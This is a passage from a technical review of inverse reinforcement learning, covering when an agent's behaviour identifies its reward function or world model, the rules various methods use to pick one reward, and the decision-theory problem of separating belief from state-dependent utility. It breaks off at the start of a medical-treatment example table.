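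2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however the tasks are chosen. For ten unknown numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also show that no method can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε) in the worst case.

This guarantee limits the number of mistakes but does not ensure that the machine learns the reward. If the same task recurs every day, the machine can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, so it learns nothing more about why the person acts that way. The guarantee holds only if the person notices every policy that is more than ε worse than the best, demonstrates optimal behaviour, and keeps the same underlying reward throughout.

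### Demonstrators who all make mistakes

Imperfect demonstrators can also narrow the set if the observer knows roughly how imperfect each one is. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assign each demonstrator an upper limit on the reward lost compared with the best policy, and discard any reward function under which a demonstrator would have lost more. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set. If the demonstrators together cover enough situations, the best policy under the true reward function is also optimal, or nearly so, under every remaining reward function, even though nobody has demonstrated that policy.

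Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, using simulated demonstrators who each knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. This shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. Under a standard method that fits one reward to everyone's behaviour, it only fell from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour and most demonstrators misused most portals. In a second test, they trained a small language model on the behaviour of demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The trained model scored a correct answer above one with an error about 75% of the time with all five demonstrators, up from 64% with one.

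These results depend on limits that the observer has to supply, and setting them too strictly can exclude the true reward, while setting them too loosely excludes very little. A constant reward also passes every test. Kim and colleagues avoid selecting it by choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy, so the scores reflect this inductive bias as well as the demonstrations.

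### Players who respond to one another

When an agent responds to another agent, the other agent's behaviour is part of its environment. For example, suppose poachers choose between two areas, and rangers spend half their time in each. The appeal of each area depends on the average of what the poachers gain there when the rangers are away and what they lose when the rangers are present. Poachers may avoid an area because it has few animals or because the penalty for being caught there is especially severe. As long as the rangers keep the same schedule, further observation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

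*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader (here, the rangers) commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. It proves that in some games, observing responses to only one leader policy is not enough to reliably find a good policy for the leader, however many responses are observed. Changing the schedule gives new information because it changes the weights in the average.

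Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses each leader policy for what the follower's response will reveal about the follower's reward. After K responses, the loss from planning with the inferred reward is proportional to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many responses. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed all the alternatives they tried. The guarantee covers games in which each player makes a single choice per round, and it assumes an entropy-regularised follower whose reward is a weighted sum of known features.

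### Comparisons between trajectories

Instead of watching what people do, an observer can ask which of two trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, they prefer. Skalse and colleagues compare sources of data by the changes to the reward that each source fails to detect. One source is less ambiguous than another if it detects every change that the other detects and at least one more. They also point out that processing data cannot remove ambiguity, because if two rewards produce the same data, any calculation on those data gives the same result for both.

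A single question can distinguish the rewards in the two-room example. Suppose we ask someone in A to compare one press of "move" with one press of "stay", counting only the reward for that step. Someone with the button reward prefers "move", someone with the toll reward prefers "stay", and someone with the room reward is indifferent. The comparison isolates immediate reward, just as a discount factor of 0 does. But people may also consider what they could do next from B, in which case their answers reflect the same totals as their behaviour and no longer distinguish the rewards.

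The table shows which changes an observer could detect with unlimited data. Its entries hold if people compare trajectories by their discounted sums of rewards and make mistakes less often when those sums differ more. A fragment is a trajectory that stops after a few steps.

| Change to the reward | Policy of an entropy-regularised agent | Comparisons of endless trajectories from one starting state | Comparisons of fragments |
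|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average | Not detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Adding a constant to every reward | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable if fragments differ in length |

Potential shaping cancels out over an infinite trajectory, but in a fragment that ends, the potential of the last state remains. We can therefore learn about this potential by comparing fragments with different endings. We can also use comparisons to learn how reward is divided between next states, because each trajectory includes the state that followed every step.

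If people never made mistakes, their comparisons of single steps would show which steps have higher rewards but not how much higher. Comparisons of longer fragments would narrow this down, for example by showing whether one very good step is worth two mediocre ones.

An observer can also ask how someone would feel about steps that never happen in the current environment, such as pressing "stay" in A and arriving in B. The answer would help predict what the person would do if the buttons were rewired.

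### How much ambiguity survives a change of environment?

Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the environment can cause large errors for an observer who has only the old behaviour. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where the distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way. If the dynamics change at all, even in a single state, the rewards that fitted the old behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1. This holds for all three behavioural models they compare and for any behaviour the observer might have seen.

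In the rewired button example, the old behaviour does not determine the reward for the new step from A to B. A reward of a million favours policies that take that step as often as possible, and a reward of minus a million favours policies that avoid it, so the two rank policies in nearly opposite orders. A slight change in the transition probabilities has the same effect if the rewards are large enough, because rewards that cancelled out under the old probabilities no longer do so under the new ones.

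Skalse and Abate prove the same result for any change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next. Shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was designed for. If the discount factor falls from γ₁ to γ₂, an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) remains for entering state s′. The toll reward has a potential of −10 in B, so a fall from 0.9 to 0 leaves a penalty of 9 for entering B, which is why the impatient agent stays in A. A fall from 0.9 to 0.89 leaves a penalty of only 0.1, but the penalty would be 10 if the potential were −1,000, and the behaviour at 0.9 is consistent with either potential.

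These results are compatible with Cao and colleagues' theorem, which uses behaviour from both environments and assumes that each action has the same average reward in both. If rewards depend on the next state, a change in the dynamics can change that average. Observing behaviour with a second discount factor under the old dynamics would then determine each action's average reward, but not how the reward depends on the next state.

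The worst case also requires very large rewards. If the observer knows that every step's reward is between −10 and 10, moving 1% of the probability from one next state to another changes an action's average reward by at most 0.2. These limits are much less useful for the rewired button, because the reward for the new step could still be anywhere in that range.

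## How do inverse reinforcement learning methods pick one objective?

A machine that plans with an inferred objective needs one reward function, but the feasible set contains infinitely many. Every inverse reinforcement learning method that returns a single reward must therefore select one, either by an explicit rule or as a side effect of how it searches. The way it selects amounts to an assumption about the agent, which the behaviour being fitted cannot confirm. Most current methods take their assumptions from a few papers published between 1987 and 2018.

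### Maximum margin

Ng and Russell's method from 2000 assumes an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. For each state, it computes how much more total reward the observed action yields than the best alternative. It adds up these differences, subtracts a penalty for large rewards, and chooses the reward within fixed bounds that maximises the result. Linear programming can do this efficiently.

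In the two rooms, "move" in A and "stay" in B each beat the alternative by 0.9 × (R(B) − R(A)). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the method returns 1 for B and −1 for A when the penalty is below 1.8 per unit of reward. Above 1.8, it returns zero for both rooms. The behaviour determines only which room is better, so the size of the difference comes from the bounds and the penalty. Using this rule means assuming that the agent had strong reasons for what it did, so the method would return the same reward for someone who slightly prefers B as for someone who can't bear A.

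Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng kept the margin in 2004 but stopped trying to find the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on a list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until no weights give the demonstrator a noticeable lead. At that point, some mixture of the listed policies collects almost the same amount of each feature as the demonstrator. This mixture performs almost as well as the demonstrator under any weights of limited size, including the true ones, so the algorithm does not need to identify them. The guarantee fails if the demonstrator cares about something the features leave out.

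### Maximum entropy

Many different mixtures of behaviour can collect the same amount of each feature. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random one, which is the probability distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy among those that match the observed feature totals. In a deterministic environment, this makes the probability of each trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. To find the reward weights, the algorithm repeatedly predicts the feature totals and raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than predicted.

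Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for entropy-regularised agents and unlimited data, a standard form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives the same answer as maximum likelihood, which picks the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. With limited data, the two can differ if the environment is random. In that case the maximum-entropy problem is still convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, but the maximum-likelihood problem is generally no longer convex.

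The principle of maximum entropy selects a distribution over behaviour, but whether it also yields a unique reward depends on the features. One example is the agent that chooses "move" in A and "stay" in B 80% of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the only feature is being in B, only a weight of 1.54 fits. If each button in each room has its own weight, every reward in the feasible set fits, and the search procedure determines which one is returned. Potential shaping changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the gradient, which compares observed and predicted totals, never moves the weights in a shaping direction. Gradient ascent from weights of zero therefore ends at the fitting reward with the smallest sum of squares. This reward is 0.73 for "stay" in B, −0.73 for "stay" in A, 0.04 for "move" in A and −0.04 for "move" in B. A search that started from other weights would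 generally return a different reward that predicts the same behaviour.

### Which formulas assume a short-sighted agent?

Cao and colleagues remark that many methods in this family tacitly assume a short-sighted agent. Their remark concerns a formula that multiplies the probabilities of all the random transitions in a trajectory by the exponential of its total reward. An agent cannot control the random outcomes of its actions. To read the formula as the true transition probabilities combined with a policy, Cao and colleagues take the probability of each action to be proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. An entropy-regularised agent with λ = 1 acts this way if all states have the same value, because it then has no reason to look ahead.

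Suppose an agent can accept or decline a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning a reward of 10 on the next step. Ignoring discounting, a forward-looking entropy-regularised agent values the ticket at 0.1 and accepts it 52% of the time. A short-sighted agent sees no immediate difference and accepts it 50% of the time. Taken literally, the trajectory formula predicts an acceptance rate of more than 99%, because it multiplies the weight of a winning trajectory by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. It also implies that more than 99% of accepted tickets win, although the known odds are 1%.

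This problem does not affect every maximum-entropy method. In a deterministic environment with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the formula exactly describes a forward-looking entropy-regularised agent. Ziebart's (2010) *maximum causal entropy* version also works in random environments, because each choice depends only on what the agent knows at the time. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) likewise limits the criticism to the trajectory formula under random transitions, and adds that the usual derivation of adversarial methods starts from that formula.

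Assuming a constant value function also selects a reward, and no data can contradict this assumption. If the constant is zero and λ is 1, the reward is log π, which only restates the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that inverse reinforcement learning restricted to rewards of this form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly. A machine that makes this assumption is therefore copying the demonstrator, even though its output looks like an objective.

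### A prior over rewards

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007 that the observer should state its assumptions as a prior, which is the probability of each reward function before it sees any behaviour. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed actions under each reward, which they modelled by assuming a Boltzmann-rational agent. The result is a posterior distribution over rewards, which the method explores by random sampling. A machine that needs a single reward can use the posterior's average.

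All rewards in the feasible set give the observed actions the same probability, so more data shift probability from rewards outside the set to rewards inside it, but never change the relative probability of two rewards inside it. Suppose the prior in the two-room example treats the four rewards as independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density of the room reward is then about 1.3 times that of the button reward, both before any observations and after a million steps.

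With unlimited data, the posterior mean under this prior is the reward that gradient ascent found above, because a normal prior centred on zero favours small reward values. The full posterior also shows how uncertain the observer remains, which the mean alone does not. In the directions that correspond to shaping, the posterior stays exactly as wide as the prior.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

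Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018, trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The policy generates behaviour, and the classifier learns to distinguish it from the demonstrator's. For each step from s to s′, the classifier computes a score

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g and h are neural networks. The first is meant to learn the reward, and the other two terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb any part of the score that shaping explains. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as exp(score) / (exp(score) + π(a|s)), where π is the current policy. The policy then learns to maximise the score plus an entropy bonus.

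If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the demonstrator's, so the classifier's estimated probability is one half at every step and the score equals log π. Kang points out that an observer could get the same information by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action. The reward comes from how the method divides the score between g and h. If g could also depend on the action, any h would work, and the whole feasible set would remain.

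The restriction to states makes the division unique in the two rooms. In A, the two buttons lead to different rooms and their scores must differ by 1.39, so 0.9 × (h(B) − h(A)) = 1.39 and h(B) − h(A) = 1.54. Substituting this into the scores for "stay" in each room gives g(B) − g(A) = 1.54, which is the room reward apart from an added constant. The method would return this reward for any agent with the same policy, including one that has the button reward and doesn't care which room it is in.

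Kang lists the conditions for recovering the true reward up to a constant: the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, training reaches the exact solution, and the environment's states are sufficiently connected. For the last condition, two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and chains of such links must connect all states. This fails if, for example, every action in a morning state leads to an evening state and vice versa. With a discount factor of 0.9, we can then add 9 to the reward of every morning state and subtract 10 from that of every evening state without changing any of the agent's choices.

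Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues' condition doesn't state precisely what the agent's actions must be able to do, and is too weak on some readings. For example, an agent with only one action reveals nothing about its objective, however well the states connect. Cao and colleagues also extend the result to random environments in which the agent has enough sufficiently different actions. In random environments, the original algorithm's score uses only the next state that occurred, whereas the agent's choice depended on an average over possible next states. Kang notes that a 2024 variant fixes this by estimating the average with a learned model of the dynamics, but still needs the actions to be different enough.

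### A reference action

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice usually fix the reward of one *reference action* in each state, typically at zero. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that this determines all the other rewards if the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the distribution of the private circumstances that affect people's choices. Kang sets out the proof as a calculation that uses only the policy and these known quantities:

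1. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities gives the gap between their totals, as before.
2. Since the reference action has no immediate reward, its total is just the discounted value of the next state. This gives an equation for the value function alone, V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(reference action|s), where the average is over the states that may follow the reference action.
3. Each action's total follows from the first two steps. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves its immediate reward.

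If "stay" is the reference action in the two rooms, the second step gives V(A) = 0.9 × V(A) + 1.61 and V(B) = 0.9 × V(B) + 0.22, so V(A) = 16.09 and V(B) = 2.23. The third step gives a reward of 13.86 for "move" in A and −13.86 for "move" in B.

For John Rust's 1987 study of how a bus company replaced its engines, Kang uses replacement as the reference action and fixes its payoff in advance. Fixing the payoff adds evidence if the value comes from a reliable record of costs, but setting a reward to zero because the observer does not know it adds only a convention.

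Rust's own algorithm also narrows the possible rewards before using any data, by assuming a formula with only a few unknown parameters. For each guess at these parameters, an inner loop computes the value function, and an outer loop adjusts the guess to make the observed choices more probable. The inner loop requires a lot of computation when there are many state variables, since six variables with ten grid points each produce a million states.

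### Three rules applied to one policy

The table shows the reward each rule selects for the 80% policy in the two rooms. In the last row, the reference action is "move" instead of "stay".

| Rule | "Stay" in A | "Move" in A | "Stay" in B | "Move" in B | What the agent likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state has a value of zero | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | Pressing its usual buttons |
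| The reward depends only on the room | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | Being in B |
| "Stay" is worth zero | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | Leaving A, and not having to leave B |
| "Move" is worth zero | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | Staying in B rather than in A |

Under the third reward function, an agent in A passes up a reward of 13.86 one time in five. It can still collect that reward on the next step, so waiting loses only a tenth of it, or 1.39. An agent that leaves B loses 13.86 but can regain 12.48, after discounting, by returning, so its net loss is also 1.39. This difference in value between staying and leaving produces the 80% policy.

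The three rules pick rewards that give the agent different preferences about where to start. With the first reward it is indifferent, with the second it prefers B, and with the third it prefers A, where it can still collect a large reward. The predicted behaviour also differs in the rewired room, where "stay" leads to B and "move" does not. As before, the agent with the first reward keeps to its usual button and the agent with the second switches to "stay". The agent with the third reward presses "move" almost every time, because it now gets 13.86 for each press without leaving the room.

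Kang calls the reference-action rule a normalisation rather than a restriction because, for any policy an entropy-regularised agent could have, some reward that sets the reference action to zero fits it. This is true of the observed behaviour, but the choice of reference action can still matter a great deal for predictions, as the rewired room shows. If "move" is the reference action instead, the agent has no reason to press it repeatedly in the rewired room and usually presses "stay" to get to B.

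### Least squares and learning rates

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward with the smallest average square among those that fit the behaviour, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it. In the two-room example, the demonstrator spends 80% of its time in B, and the rule gives 0.29 for "stay" in B, −0.47 for "move" in B, −0.40 for "move" in A and −1.16 for "stay" in A. Rare actions get little weight, so their rewards can be large in magnitude without adding much to the average. Belomestny and colleagues say that their rule picks a standard representative of the feasible set and does not remove the ambiguity.

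When the target is unique, we can ask how quickly an estimate approaches it. Belomestny and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2β/(2β + d)), apart from logarithmic factors. Here N is the number of observed steps, d is the number of dimensions of the state, and β measures how smoothly the actions' totals vary between states. If β is 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many observations in two dimensions and about 11 times as many in ten. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a closely related problem in which the shaping term is already known, so no algorithm could do much better in general.

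Learning is faster if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights and the excess mismatch between predicted and observed behaviour then both shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for the mismatch gave only 1/√n. Halving the mismatch therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. In deterministic environments where some set of weights describes the demonstrator correctly, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights. In random environments, it is not yet known whether any method can be both statistically optimal and fast to compute.

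The result assumes that different feature weights always produce different behaviour, but not that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. If it isn't, the estimate converges just as quickly to the weights that best match the behaviour, so the margin of error can be narrow even though the inferred reward is wrong.

### Keeping the whole set

Some recent methods postpone the choice. Kim and colleagues' method for imperfect demonstrators, described in the previous section, keeps a set of rewards and never discards one merely because another fits better. They construct data for which they prove that every reward left in the set makes the best policy almost optimal, while a maximum-entropy method that fits one reward to all the demonstrations has an error that does not shrink.

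The set still includes constant rewards, and a solver may return one of them, depending on how it breaks ties. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest penalising high rewards for steps nobody demonstrated, in addition to maximising the demonstrators' lead over a poor baseline policy. They also suggest adding constraints if the observer knows how much better one demonstrator is than another.

Maximising the agent's lead over a baseline policy is a version of the maximum-margin rule. Suppose an optimal agent starts in either room with equal probability, and rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1. If the baseline policy presses buttons at random, the rule assigns all the reward to pressing "stay" in B, because the agent does this most often compared with the baseline. A reward for "move" in A would also fit the agent's behaviour, but the rule assigns it none because the agent makes that move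 at most once.

### Rewards written by language models

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions as Python programs. From examples of expert behaviour, the model writes several candidate programs. The method scores each one by how well it separates expert states from other states, using the classifier from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It then gives the model the states that a program got wrong and prompts it to revise the program. The method keeps the best programs for the next round.

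Sapora and colleagues tested this on BabyAI, a collection of simulated tasks in which an agent follows instructions such as going to a red ball. With eight demonstrations per task, the method found programs that perfectly separated expert states from the others, including in examples the language model had not seen. An agent trained on a single program for all the tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward. An adversarial imitation method with 2,000 demonstrations per task reached 31%.

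Eight demonstrations are consistent with many reward functions, so the choice among them must depend mostly on something else. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model's prior knowledge provides a powerful inductive bias. A program that checks whether the agent has reached the red ball is more natural to write than one that checks for an arbitrary set of positions, even if both fit the demonstrations. This bias helps as long as the expert's goal is one that the model would generate. On OpenMatchingDoor, one of three tasks that Sapora and colleagues designed to avoid overlap with public code, agents succeeded 35% of the time with the inferred reward and 79% with the true one.

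A person can read the selected reward when it is written as a program, unlike when it is a neural network. But if a program separates the examples well and still trains agents poorly, the method prompts the language model to rewrite it so that the reward rises steadily along the expert's path. This can speed up learning considerably, but it may also change the reward in ways that the expert's behaviour does not support. A line of code that rewards the agent for approaching a door is therefore weak evidence that the expert valued being near doors, since it may be there to aid training.

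### Inductive bias as a set of likely rewards

Skalse and Abate represent a learner's inductive bias as a set of likely reward functions, such as those that are zero in most states. Suppose the true reward belongs to this set with probability 1 − δ, and the learner returns a member of the set whenever one fits the behaviour. Suppose also that any two members that produce the same behaviour are equivalent for the observer's purpose. If the behavioural model is correct, the learner's answer is equivalent to the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ.

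Whether the members of the set produce different behaviour is a mathematical question, which an observer can answer by calculation from the environment and the behavioural model. The value of δ is an empirical question, because it depends on what the agent is like. In the two rooms, the rewards that depend only on the room pass the mathematical test, and so do the rewards with "stay" at zero, since each set contains only one reward that fits the 80% policy, apart from an added constant. An observer might have good reason to think that an agent cares only about where it is, but would need independent evidence, such as the bus company's accounts, to think that "stay" is worth exactly zero in both rooms.

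Behaviour can sometimes reveal a mistake about the first set, as in the earlier case of an agent that stays in B only 60% of the time. The second set contains a reward for every policy an entropy-regularised agent could have in the two rooms, so no choice the agent makes there could reveal the same mistake about the second set.

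## Can behaviour reveal how an agent thinks its world works?

In the cases so far, the observer knew the dynamics and assumed that the agent knew them too. If the agent's world model may be wrong, the observer has to infer both what the agent wants and what it expects its actions to do. This is hard because every choice depends on the two together. Suppose someone rates the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at 1. They take it if the nuisance of getting wet, multiplied by the probability they assign to rain, is more than 1. Someone who assigns rain a probability of 0.5 and rates getting wet at 4 takes the umbrella, because the product is 2. So does someone who assigns rain a probability of 0.1 and rates getting wet at 20.

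An observer could hand these two people heavier and heavier umbrellas. Both would leave the umbrella at home once the burden of carrying it exceeded 2, so the experiment would reveal the product but neither of its factors. The product is enough to predict their choices while their beliefs stay the same. But if both hear a forecast they trust that puts the chance of rain at 0.2, the first person's product falls to 0.8 and they leave the ordinary umbrella at home, while the second person's rises to 4 and they take it.

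### What would a bet on rain settle?

One remedy is to offer both people a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. If a pound is worth the same to them whether or not it rains, the first person will pay up to 50p for the ticket and the second up to 10p.

The ticket gives no information about the rest of their world models. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 might think that umbrellas work only half the time and count getting wet as a loss of 8. The umbrella then reduces their expected loss by 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2, as before. The bet on rain would establish the probability they give to rain, but separating how well they think umbrellas work from how much they mind getting wet would take another bet, on whether people with umbrellas stay dry.

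The ticket can also fail to reveal how likely someone thinks rain is. Suppose someone who gives rain a chance of 0.1 has no money for a taxi, so an extra pound is worth nine times as much to them on a wet day as on a dry one. If they buy the ticket for 50p, they have a 10% chance of gaining 50p on a wet day and a 90% chance of losing 50p on a dry one. The gain and loss balance once weighted by what money is worth to them each day, so this person will also pay up to 50p.

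Decision theorists call rain and no rain *states of nature*, and they call a person's utility *state-dependent* if the same outcome is worth more in one state than in another. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that choices between bets can't identify the beliefs of someone who maximises expected utility. Suppose the person gives each state s a probability p(s) and values an outcome x at u(x). Take any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of them is zero, and multiply the utility of everything that happens in state s by p(s)/q(s). Then

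q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x) = p(s) × u(x),

so every option has the same expected utility as before, and the person makes the same choices. For example, we can lower the chance of rain from 0.5 to 0.1 if we multiply the value of everything that happens in the rain by 5 and of everything that happens in dry weather by 5/9. This rescaling does for beliefs what potential shaping does for rewards.

If we assume by default that utility is the same in every state, the probabilities we infer depend on the units of payment, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pointed out in 1990. To adapt their example, suppose a dollar will buy one euro if a certain party wins an election and half a euro if it loses. A trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the party wins and a dollar if it loses. If dollars have the same value in both states, the trader gives each result a probability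 of 1/2. But the trader is also indifferent between one euro if the party wins and half a euro if it loses, so if euros have the same value in both states, the trader gives a win a probability of 1/3.

Behaviour can reveal some kinds of state-dependence but not others. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers a surgeon, Mr Smith, who bets on whether his wife will survive an operation. In one version, he would become more cautious with money if she died. He might then prefer to bet on an unlikely kind of success when the prize is 100 but on failure when the prize is 9. No single set of probabilities explains both bets, so an observer could detect the state-dependence. In another version, he would enjoy everything half as much without her. If he gives survival a probability of 1/2, all his bets are consistent with a probability of 2/3. If nothing would matter to him after her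 death, he bets as though her death were impossible.

Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard account of how choices reveal probabilities, knew about the problem. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023), Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that it was serious but that he would live with it until someone found something better.

### Evidence that separates belief from value

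One proposal is to ask people about situations in which their own beliefs do not matter. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derived probabilities and state-dependent utilities together by adding hypothetical preferences to actual ones. We might ask someone to compare "rain and £50 for certain" with an even chance of "rain and £100" or "no rain and nothing". The question supplies the probabilities, so the answer depends only on what the person values. Ordinary bets reveal products of probability and utility, so once we know the utilities, we can divide them out to find the probabilities. But nobody can actually choose between a world where rain is certain and one where it is not. Baccelli concludes that this method relies on something other than choices, and argues that any complete solution must do the same.

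Another proposal is to use larger payments. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) presents an experimental design for measuring the beliefs of people with state-dependent preferences. Tsakas explains that the design assumes a limit on utility in each state and approximates beliefs more closely as the payments grow. The payments therefore have to be either extremely expensive or hypothetical.

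Tsakas proposes a method that uses only ordinary bets. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover within a year. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she gives recovery a probability of 0.9. If it is worth three times as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, the same indifference implies a probability of 0.75.

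Now suppose he takes part in a drug trial, with an even chance of receiving the drug or a placebo, and she doesn't know which he got. The observer offers her bets on which it was, but some of the bets count only if he recovers and others only if he does not. Within each group of bets, his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so the value she places on money in that state cancels out. Suppose her bets show that, if he recovers, she will give the drug a probability of 2/3, and if he does not, 1/4. Her overall probability for the drug must be 1/2, which is only possible if she gives recovery a probability of 0.6:

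0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5.

It also follows that she gives him a 40% chance of recovery on the placebo and 80% on the drug. The method works only if she thinks the drug makes a difference and doesn't care which treatment he received once she knows whether he has recovered. Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers also replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend.

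Choices can be more informative if people can change the odds as well as bet on them. For instance, an archer who bets on missing can miss on purpose. The rescaling above works because the ratio p(s)/q(s) is the same for every choice, and it can fail if each choice has its own probabilities. Baccelli proves that it always fails if the person can vary the probabilities in as many independent ways as there are states. The proof assumes that changing the odds takes no extra effort and that the value of an outcome in a given state does not depend on the option chosen. The same argument covers some people who cannot influence events but do not maximise expected utility, such as those who judge each option by the worst probabilities they consider possible. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* similarly finds that utilities and beliefs are often uniquely identifiable outside expected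 utility theory.

### An agent that can reach many goals

Suppose instead that the observer knows the objective. An agent that wants to be in B and presses "move" in A might expect "move" to reach B every time, or only slightly more often than "stay" does. The observer gets a few such comparisons between actions from a single goal, and many more if the agent can pursue many goals.

Richens and colleagues use this to recover the dynamics from an agent's policy. Their algorithm gives the agent a choice between two goals and records which one it pursues. Suppose "move" in A works 70% of the time. The agent has to press "move" in A ten times, returning to A after each attempt. Its two possible goals are to reach B more than r times or to reach it at most r times. If r is 6, the first goal has a 65% chance of success, so a perfectly competent agent chooses it. If r is 7, the second goal has a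 62% chance, so the agent switches. An observer who knows only that the switch happens at 7 can infer that "move" works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 presses instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

Richens and colleagues prove a bound for agents that are not perfect. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can pursue in sequence, and let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any goal of that length is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the algorithm's estimate P̂ satisfies

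|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent that can handle 101 sub-goals. The same bound holds for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it can handle 1,001 sub-goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. Small probabilities are harder to recover accurately relative to their size. If P is 0.001, the bound for the perfect agent with 101 sub-goals is 0.0045, more than four times P.

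The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see every state and reach any state from any other, and that the dynamics do not change. The agent must also accept whatever goal the observer sets, which a laboratory animal or a shopper will not do. Under these assumptions, the observer needs only evidence that the agent is competent, not a theory of how it plans.

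An agent's behaviour can reveal how it thinks its world works only if the agent looks more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent's goals must all be met on the next step, its policy can be optimal without revealing anything definite about the transition probabilities. An agent with a discount factor of 0 reveals even less, because it doesn't care where its actions lead.

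Richens and colleagues trained agents on varying amounts of experience in an environment with 20 states and five actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The algorithm still recovered the dynamics with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The algorithm recovers the true dynamics because the theorem defines competence as success in the real environment. To recover a mistaken world model, the observer must instead assume that the agent's policy would be nearly optimal if that model were true. The same algorithm then returns the agent's model. In both versions, the theorem establishes only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't apply to networks trained only to predict, which have no goals to reach.

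### Predicting an agent from one training environment

Even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities may not reveal what causes what. If two variables always change together, an agent can reach every goal without modelling which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues note that the direction of causation matters once someone changes one variable directly, because the agent then needs to know whether the other will change too.

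Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict in such a case after watching an AI system in one environment. They assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning its world model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows each of its decisions in the training environment. They also assume that the system chooses whatever is best according to its world model, and that the observer can see the utility it receives, on a scale from 0 to 1.

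In their main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, which we call the tablet and the injection. Recovery depends on both the treatment and the patient's blood pressure. The system now has to treat patients who take a second drug that controls their blood pressure. The table shows two world models, each with five equally common types of patient. Neither the system nor the observer can see a patient's type.

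| Patient type | Is blood pressure already controlled? | What works in training | What works with the second drug: model 1 | What works with the second drug: model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
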